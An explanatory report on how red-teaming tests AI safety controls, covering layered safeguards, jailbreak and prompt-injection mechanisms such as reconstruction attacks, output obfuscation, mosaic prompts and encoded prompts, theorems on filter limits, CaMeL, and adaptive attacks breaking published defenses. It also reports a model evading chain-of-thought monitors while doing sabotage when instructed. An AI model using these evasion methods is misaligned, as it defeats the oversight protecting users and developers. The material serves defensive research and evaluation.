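# How adversarial red-teaming establishes the reliability of AI safety controls

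## What safety controls are and how they are attacked

A safety control is a technical measure meant to stop an AI system from causing a particular harm. Developers put these controls, which many of them call safeguards, around the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that can explain chemistry to a student or find a flaw in a company's software can also help someone poison people or break into that company. Red-teaming means testing a control by trying to defeat it, as a real adversary would.

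Governments do some of this work. A red team led by Xander Davies at Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team gives its findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

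### One request and the layers it meets

If a person with no laboratory training asks a commercial chatbot how to make a toxic gas at home, several measures affect what happens next. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls this "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), meaning that each measure is imperfect alone but the combination makes the model very hard to misuse.

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers train the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals and reward it for declining, so it will normally refuse the plain question about the gas. But a role-play, a translation or a cipher can put the same request into a form that the training hardly covered. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, leaves open whether such training can be made reliably robust. In *Path to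 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one hostile request in twelve for the other layers to stop.

An input classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores requests for harmfulness and blocks those that score too high. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. They trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of permitted and forbidden content, which they could revise as threats changed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), then found that attackers could get past the input classifier with what they call a reconstruction attack, which scatters fragments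 of a harmful request through harmless material and leaves the model to reassemble them. A classifier can also fail because it is small. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an attacker who converses with a capable model in a language or encoding that the weaker monitor cannot follow, so a more capable model may be easier to attack.

While the model works on its answer, monitors can watch the process. Current models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and a monitor can check that text for signs of compliance with a harmful request. Other monitors use the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. The simplest is a linear probe, which turns those numbers into a probability of harm:

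p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current point in the text, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over a run of consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), because a single stray high score could otherwise cause a whole answer to be flagged. A probe needs almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. In the system Anthropic describes in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe therefore screens all traffic and sends the exchanges it flags to a stronger classifier. The probe can be over-sensitive because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

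In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) consider activation monitors harder to bypass than text filters in many cases, because they are tied to the model's own processing of its response. Monitors of written reasoning can miss misbehavior if the model keeps incriminating material out of that reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and puts less incriminating material into it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. This is a weaker finding than if Astra had evaded them unprompted.

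An output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. Attackers respond with output obfuscation, in which they have the model phrase its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the question. Cunningham and colleagues countered this with an exchange classifier, which scores the output together with the input that led to it.

Disguise can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two such attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one and 49 percent under the other. This loss is probably not reliable extra protection. It differed between the two attacks, so an attacker can look for a disguise that reduces accuracy less, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models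 become more capable.

Review after the fact catches some of what the live layers let through. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes automated review of suspicious activity, human review where needed, and account suspensions. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* explains that a user who repeatedly triggers the input filter may be warned, given reduced access or banned, though this reduces privacy somewhat. A ban also comes too late to withhold answers the user has already received. Attackers can also split a harmful task into individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI's threat analysis for Astra includes this attack, and OpenAI had already built automated systems for its GPT-5.6 models that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

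Access limits restrict who can use which model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public, with strong controls, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners, with fewer. This layer fails when somebody steals a trusted account or when a trusted user goes beyond the approved purpose. It barely exists for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute points out that users can easily remove these models' refusal training and switch off the monitors, and that the developer cannot patch a copy it no longer hosts.

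How much protection the layers give together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks and their misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" them. Only an attack can show whether the layers still miss different attacks when someone is searching for an input that gets past all of them.

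### Two errors and one threshold

The system blocks a request when the classifier's score is above a threshold chosen by the developer. The classifier can miss a harmful request, or it can block a harmless one (a false positive), as when a nurse asks about the signs of an overdose and gets a refusal. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. The invented figures below are for a chatbot that receives 100 harmful and 100,000 harmless requests in a day.

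| Block if the score is above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 4,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 25 more harmful requests but blocks 280 more harmless ones, about 11 for each additional harmful one stopped. Lowering it further to 0.2 stops only 12 more harmful requests and blocks 3,700 more harmless ones, about 308 for each. Because harmful requests are rare, nearly 98 percent of the requests blocked at this lowest threshold are harmless.

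Developers often start by deciding what refusal rate they will accept. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the classifiers they compared so that each would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and then tested how well the classifiers withstood attack. Without a fixed refusal rate, such comparisons mean little, since any classifier looks robust if it blocks enough. For the same reason, Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, reports both how often the filters it compares miss harmful requests and how often they block harmless ones. In live use, the 2025 system refused 0.38 percent of traffic, and its 2026 successor flagged 0.05 percent.

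Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a "safety margin". It made the cybersecurity margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing this would frustrate users. It later narrowed the biology margin so that the classifier blocks far fewer harmless questions, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains. A margin also protects against some attacks, because a trick that gets a request just past the classifier may yield only harmless material.

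A classifier that sees only text cannot tell whether some requests are harmful, because that depends on who is asking and whose permission they have. Breaking into a computer network, for example, can be a crime or a paid security test. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from doing such work until the company has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

The table also rests on an unstated assumption that the 100 harmful requests don't change, but a person who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again.

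### How red teams attack and keep score

A red team needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill, time and money they have. For biology, OpenAI's system card for Astra distinguishes a novice who pursues a known pathogen from an expert who pursues a new one. The choice of attacker affects what counts as a failure. OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that a real attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That is plausible for the novice, but an expert who lacks one piece of information may need much less help.

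A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safety controls, for instance by presenting a forbidden question as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI calls it a "reusable key" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and estimates what an attacker would pay to find one. Definitions differ on how many requests it must work on. Sharma and colleagues require a majority of the test questions and Timm and colleagues require 75 percent, so a jailbreak that works on 60 percent meets only the first definition.

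In a prompt injection, an attacker targets a user by hiding instructions in material that the user's AI system will read. For example, a web page might contain instructions for an AI assistant to forward its user's email. OpenAI also uses the term for users' attempts to override a developer's instructions, which it calls "direct" prompt injection.

An attack class is a family of attacks that share a mechanism, such as hiding a request in a cipher. Blocking the exact wording of one prompt doesn't block the mechanism, so other attacks in the class can still work. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and calculated that these combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They rewrote the published prompts before using them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording.

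A static attack is fixed in advance, like a list of old jailbreaks run against a new model. An adaptive attack changes in response to its target, like a program that reads each refusal and rewrites its prompt. An attack that sends several messages is still static if the attacker scripted them all beforehand. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran four families of automated attack over 7,826 harmful requests. Almost all the static disguises failed, and most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive. The leaderboard of Timm and colleagues leaves out adaptive attacks because they are expensive, so a clean result there shows resistance only to static attacks.

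The usual measure of an attack is its success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which it obtains the harmful result. ASR@N is the share on which it succeeds within N attempts. On a set of 1,810 prompt injections from the testing company Gray Swan, Astra's estimated ASR@15 was 8.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own prompt-injection tests, Astra withstood 99.79 percent of attacks, counted one query at a time. The two Astra figures come from different attacks, but even on the same attacks ASR@15 would be higher than the single-query success rate, because the attacker has 15 chances to succeed instead of one.

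A judge, either a person or a model, also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and the standard can change between versions of the same study. The Italian institute first used a majority vote of three models, but the later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), required at least four of five models to agree. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 responses and found that it counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of successful ones. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 80 percent of requests would score about 62 percent, below their threshold for a universal jailbreak. Their counts are therefore more likely too low than too high.

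Most public evidence on how far anyone can rely on safety controls comes from controls against misuse and prompt injection. Controls against an AI system's own misbehaviour raise the same question, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the same detection methods can serve both purposes. The public evidence bears on three questions: why a control must be deliberately attacked before anyone relies on it, when its developers could instead measure its errors on ordinary traffic; why some attacks still succeed after developers have fixed every weakness they know of; and what anyone can say about the risk from classes of attack that nobody has tried.

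## What theory says: chosen inputs and the limits of filtering

### Average error and chosen inputs

An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is an average over the requests people happen to send. An attacker picks requests that seem likely to get through, so the attacker's success rate can be far higher than that average.

Suppose that a filter misses one harmful input in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random harmful inputs will, with 99 percent probability, find no miss at all. An attacker who tries a million random inputs gets at least one through with probability

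1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

That attacker guesses blindly, but one who learns from refusals needs far fewer attempts. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies a spammer who can find out only whether a message passes. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one that passes, tests a point halfway between them, and keeps the half that contains the boundary between blocked and passing messages. Twenty such tests narrow the range by a factor of about a million. The full method repeats this search in many directions, but the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the number of features the filter uses.

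Their proof assumes that the filter stays fixed, that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values, and that either the blocked or the passed inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. A linear probe meets the last condition. But someone attacking a chatbot can't set the model's activations directly and has to find text that produces them, so the figure of twenty tests is not an estimate for a real system. Guided search also beats random testing in less idealized settings. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports finding the failures of trained agents with 198 times fewer samples in one case and 3,100 times fewer in another.

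Random tests have a further weakness, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues describe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion times from one that never fails, since a million trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the first. Ordinary testing and attack estimate different quantities:

ordinary error = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

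error under attack = E[ max L(f(x′), y) ]

Here f is the classifier, y the correct answer, L the loss from a mistake, and E an average over ordinary inputs x. In the second line, x′ ranges over everything the attacker could substitute for x. A few hundred random samples estimate the first quantity well but not the second, because the worst x′ may not be among them. A tester can only search for it, and the loss on the worst input found so far is a lower bound on the largest possible loss. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works.

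*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that come from attackers, times their chance of success, times the smallest loss that a success causes. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and then does at least $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. This lower bound does not depend on the filter's average error on ordinary traffic.

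Geometry is another reason to distrust a low average error rate. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves, for points on a sphere, that any classifier with a given error rate must have errors within a certain average distance of its inputs, and that this distance is short when the space has many dimensions. In such a space, even if all the errors form one cap around a pole covering only 1 percent of the surface, the cap reaches almost to the equator, near which most of the surface lies. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies similar reasoning to image classifiers. For one image, the predicted distance to an error, based on the error rate in random noise, was 0.246, and a deliberate search found an error at 0.189. Text has no equally natural measure of distance, so these results are at best suggestive for language models.

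### Behavior that training makes rare

Refusal training lowers the probability of a harmful answer, though seldom to zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a low enough probability would be safe. They describe the model's distribution over texts, P, as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Wolf and colleagues assume that P₋'s average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt, and that the two components stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence drawn from P₋ is at least about e^β times as likely under P₋ as under P₊.

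The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds of P₋ by about e^β. However small α is, enough sentences overcome it, and the model then continues as P₋ would. The theorem's conclusion is that some prompt brings the average score below γ + ε, for any margin ε above zero, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

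Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Meta's Llama models that log 1/α is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. A value of 18 makes α about one in 66 million. Even then, if β is 5 and ε is 0.1, a little over four sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds fewer than one and a half sentences. Some common precautions also help only modestly. If the developer draws n answers and releases the best-behaved one, the formula gains a term of log n. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more.

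The theorem is narrower than the summary people sometimes give, that users can provably elicit any behavior to which a model gives non-zero probability. If the two components become more alike as the text grows, the odds may stop rising. The score also concerns only the next sentence, while someone seeking help with a weapon needs many sentences that are correct as well as harmful. And the prompt in the proof comes from P₋, which an attacker can't access. Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to behave badly, and its text did make the original model behave badly within a few sentences. But they tested traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which require no expertise. Their theorem also leaves out external filters, which might block a prompt full of bad behavior.

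### Filters weaker than the model

Developers make input classifiers smaller than the models behind them to save computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no such filter can work. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for sealing a message so that nobody can open it without a set amount of computation. The best-known puzzle asks for

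r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to perform t squarings one after another, and that extra processors don't help.

In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful prompt with the puzzle's solution as the key, which yields digits that look random. The attacker gives these digits to a program that writes innocent prompts and normally uses random digits to choose its words, so the resulting prompts look just like innocent ones. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful prompt and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not run long enough to solve the puzzle.

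Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist an attacker and a model for which no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the attacker's prompts from the innocent ones. They designed the model in the proof to cooperate with the attacker, and they concede that its behavior is contrived. A commercial chatbot would not ordinarily look for puzzles in a user's choice of words unless somebody built or trained it to. They reply that contrived flaws have mattered before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum contracts that had looked artificial. That precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it does not make this particular attack likely. The gap in ability between filter and model is a more practical worry, because an attacker can exploit it without any cryptography. The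 UK AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker who uses an encoding that only the stronger model can follow.

The theorem for output filters is stronger in one respect, since it holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the model. But it needs the stranger assumption that no feasible computation can detect the harm in the text, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear only when somebody carries it out. The theorem does not apply where an expert can recognize a dangerous recipe by reading it. Neither result rules out monitors that use the model's internal activations, because both concern filters that work without access to its internals.

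### Disguised answers and harmless pieces

An output filter can also miss forbidden content written in code. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, assume that a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can undo. Any innocent-looking text might then be an encoded forbidden text, so a filter that must block every encoding of forbidden content has to block everything or nothing. The theorem holds for outputs of limited length, but it requires a model that encodes without mistakes and a filter that reads only the output, so it does not cover an exchange classifier, which also reads the request.

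Filtering both sides of a conversation does not stop an attacker who splits a harmful task across separate conversations, a tactic that Glukhov and colleagues call "mosaic prompts". For example, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses. A filter that judges each conversation separately must either allow those functions or refuse them to honest programmers too. However, the attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them.

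In a later paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much such answers help. If an attacker gives the correct answer to a dangerous question probability p₁ beforehand and p₂ afterwards, the leakage is

p₂ × log(p₂ / p₁)

A rise from 25 to 90 percent gives a leakage of about 1.15. In tests on biology questions, splitting a question into harmless parts leaked more than a standard automated jailbreak and triggered the filters less often.

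They then proved that limiting leakage makes a system less useful. One way to limit it is to return the model's real answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. If the worst single answer leaks 0.5 and the developer will accept a total of 0.5 over 100 independent questions, each answer may leak 0.005 on average. The system can then give a real answer only once in a hundred times, even to honest users. More selective methods can do better, but their general theorem shows that a method that keeps leakage low can be very useful only to people whose questions differ enough from the attacker's. The calculation covers conversations that the developer treats separately. Monitoring across conversations and restricting access may reduce the loss of usefulness, so the 2023 paper recommends treating the whole problem as one of computer security.

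Even a filter with unlimited computing time cannot enforce some policies exactly. Amer, Kinczel and Long call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce every finite text, they prove that an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. With an exact filter, one could decide this for any text by searching for a prompt that produces it and checking whether the filter blocks it. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program will do something harmful when it runs, so for a policy of that kind every filter makes infinitely many mistakes.

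A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them extremely rarely, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum error rate. Real models also have a maximum output length, so their set of possible outputs is finite. An exact guard for a finite set always exists in principle, although no general method can construct it from the length limit alone. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) is similarly limited. Its impossibility result applies to wrappers that alter prompts continuously while preserving usefulness. It expressly excludes filters that switch abruptly between outcomes, which would include a classifier that blocks above a threshold.

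These theorems don't show how hard it is to attack a real system. Wolf and colleagues calculate the length of a prompt but not the work needed to find it, and the proof by Ball and colleagues applies to a model that is not a commercial product. A successful attack on a particular product could take an hour, or it could take a well-funded team a year, and people can narrow that range only by attempting an attack.

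### Guarantees by design

Some guarantees do cover every attack within a stated model. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a way to certify guardrail classifiers. The final score comes from a function that always rises with its input, so the lowest score in a region can be calculated exactly, without sampling. For a classifier of the form σ(w · a + b) and a ball of radius r around a point c, the lowest input to σ is w · c + b − r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the score there is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the ball. If not, the calculation gives a counterexample. The certificate covers only the chosen region, so an attacker can still look for harmful text outside it.

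Controls on actions can offer stronger guarantees than filtering. Nobody can always determine from a program's code whether it will delete a file, but a monitor that checks every action as the program runs can block every deletion and nothing else. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor blocks exactly the harmful actions if the developer can list those actions and the monitor can observe and interrupt each one.

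CaMeL, a 2025 design, uses this kind of control against prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, explains how it works. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may use and in what order. The planning model never reads the emails or web pages that the tools return. A second, quarantined model processes that material but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security policies before every tool call. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

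CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot add an action to the plan, however the injected instruction is worded and even if it completely fools the quarantined model. This guarantee does not protect against a jailbreak, where the attacker is the user, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted.

CaMeL makes agents less flexible. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for teams of agents, it reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before it had any data, and in some tasks a necessary step becomes apparent only halfway through.

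The guarantee does not stop an injected instruction from determining which of two branches in a plan the agent follows, or from corrupting the content of a summary. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also identifies flaws in CaMeL's implementation: the software can keep labeling a value as trusted when that value depends on an untrusted condition, and repeated attempts after a policy failure can leak information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose features make it hard to analyze a program before running it.

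*The LLMbda Calculus* offers a stricter guarantee, called noninterference. Untrusted data may affect whether a program finishes, but it may not otherwise change the probabilities of anything an observer can see. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) considers this too strict for a useful agent, since people want an assistant to act on what it reads. Dongol instead compares the agent with an otherwise identical one whose model never obeys untrusted content, and requires that the real agent leak nothing the other would not. Using a computer proof checker, Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if, as soon as it first reads untrusted material, it permanently gives up every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the times when the model obeys are fixed in advance. An agent that gives up its email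 tool after reading one web page will also fail at many ordinary tasks.

Guarantees may also fail when people combine systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the team to send a summary of the applications to a colleague. The first two agents handled the instruction as data, but the coordinating agent then included it in its message to the third, which treated that message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. No agent had broken its own guarantee. Adding a separate channel for untrusted data between agents fixed the problem, but lowered success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points.

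Across 949 injected tasks for each of the five models, average attack success was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the repair. Attack success was also zero for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the GPT-5.5 result as immunity, because stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. Only the zero with the repair is supported by an argument that extends to attacks outside the benchmark.

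## Controlled experiments: defences retested by attackers who adapt

Most safety controls have not been proven to work, so the case for relying on them rests on failed attacks. Research on adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gives the wrong label, showed how weak this evidence can be. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting such images. One caught 98.5 percent of them when the attack ignored the detector, but an attack designed for it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger. The other nine also failed against attacks designed for them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine new defences relied on hiding the gradient, which attackers use to find the most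 effective small changes to an image. They worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. By 2020 nearly all developers of such defences were running adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the defence being tested. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, with simpler attacks than the developers had tried. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence. This work led to the rule that a defence must be tested by someone who knows how it works and builds an attack for it.

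### Twelve published defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models has neglected this rule. Developers typically test a new defense on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or run a generic attack program on a small budget. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted its attacks to each of twelve recent defenses.

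Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds protective text found by optimization. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

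All four kinds of attacker proposed inputs, scored the results, kept the best candidates and tried again. The gradient attack uses the model's internals to estimate which changes of wording would help. Nasr and colleagues ran it only on RPO, because such attacks are still unreliable on text. The reinforcement-learning attack used a language model with no safety training, which had 32 sessions for each test item and five tries per session, with a score after each try. Training then made the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In the search attack, one model rewrites promising earlier attempts and another grades the outcomes from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The remaining attackers were people, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

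Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's reported rate was 2 percent against the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads material that may contain injections. The search attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96 percent of the time. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO and 100 percent against Circuit Breakers, and it beat StruQ in every case tried. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it detected almost all attacks. A reinforcement-learning attack evaded it and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

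For seven of the defenses, Nasr and colleagues ran both AgentDojo's static attack and their own search attack on up to 80 scenarios. The last column gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent still completed.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
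| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed every time, even with no defence. A developer who tested only that combination could have reported a perfect score for a defence that did nothing. The static results did not rank the defences correctly either. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Model Armor let through 28 percent of static attacks and MELON let through none, but the search attack succeeded about equally often against both.

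On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the search attack's success rate from 75 percent to just under 50 percent. Smaller differences, such as the rise to 81 percent with Protect AI, may be chance, because the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a good deal between runs. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. PIGuard, the most resistant defense on Gemini, also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Part of its resistance may therefore come from blocking too much, and nobody knows how well it would work at a false-positive rate users would accept.

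The tests of MELON show roughly how much an attacker gains from knowing the defense. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request for a summary replacing the user's request, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacking model had no information about this design. Given a description of it, the attacking model soon found injections that take effect in only one of the two runs, and success rose to 95 percent. Keeping the design secret would thus have stopped about a fifth of the attacks that succeeded when it was known, which is little protection for a defense that depends on secrecy.

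Automated attackers also learn to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which exposed no real weakness. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand.

Contestants collectively beat every challenge, although nobody had told them that some of the agents had defences. The search attack was also tested on 29 of the contest's scenarios. It succeeded in 69 percent of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could attempt a scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

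A defence that somebody eventually beats can still make attacks much harder. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4 percent succeeded with MELON. On the same task with GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, MELON did not lower the success rate, which was 1.9 percent without it and 2.4 percent with it. These rates also depend on who entered and how often they resubmitted, so they are a poor measure of how much work a defence adds for a skilled attacker.

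Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the twelve defenses. They followed each defense's original test procedure, so the benchmarks differ, and they chose for each the attack they thought most likely to work. The 100 percent success rate against Circuit Breakers and the 71 percent against PIGuard come from different tasks and attackers. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted data, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The twelve therefore don't represent every defense a developer could build. The experiment does show that a low success rate under static attacks is very weak evidence of a low rate under adaptive ones. In an earlier test with similar results, Zhan and colleagues got past all eight of the prompt-injection defenses they attacked, more than half the time in each case, according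 to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

### A model that resisted the old attacks

The same gap appears when the defence is the model's own training. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports tests of an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It uses "agent hijacking" to mean prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a harmful task. The upgraded model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11 percent of the time.

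Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks they had held back, so the rise cannot be explained by fitting the attack to a few known cases. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, although they were not designed for them. A real attacker may therefore not need to know much about the setting in which an agent works.

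An average over tasks can still hide most of the risk. CAISI looked separately at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent after one attempt and 80 percent after 25. If every case were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so some cases must be far more resistant than the average suggests. The success rate for stealing data was low, but CAISI advises developers to take that task seriously because one success would do far more damage than a harmless email.

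### Whether layers multiply

Developers often respond to results like these by pointing out that they don't rely on any single defense. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this reply depends on multiplying the layers' miss rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. If they do, three layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together let through only 0.1 percent.

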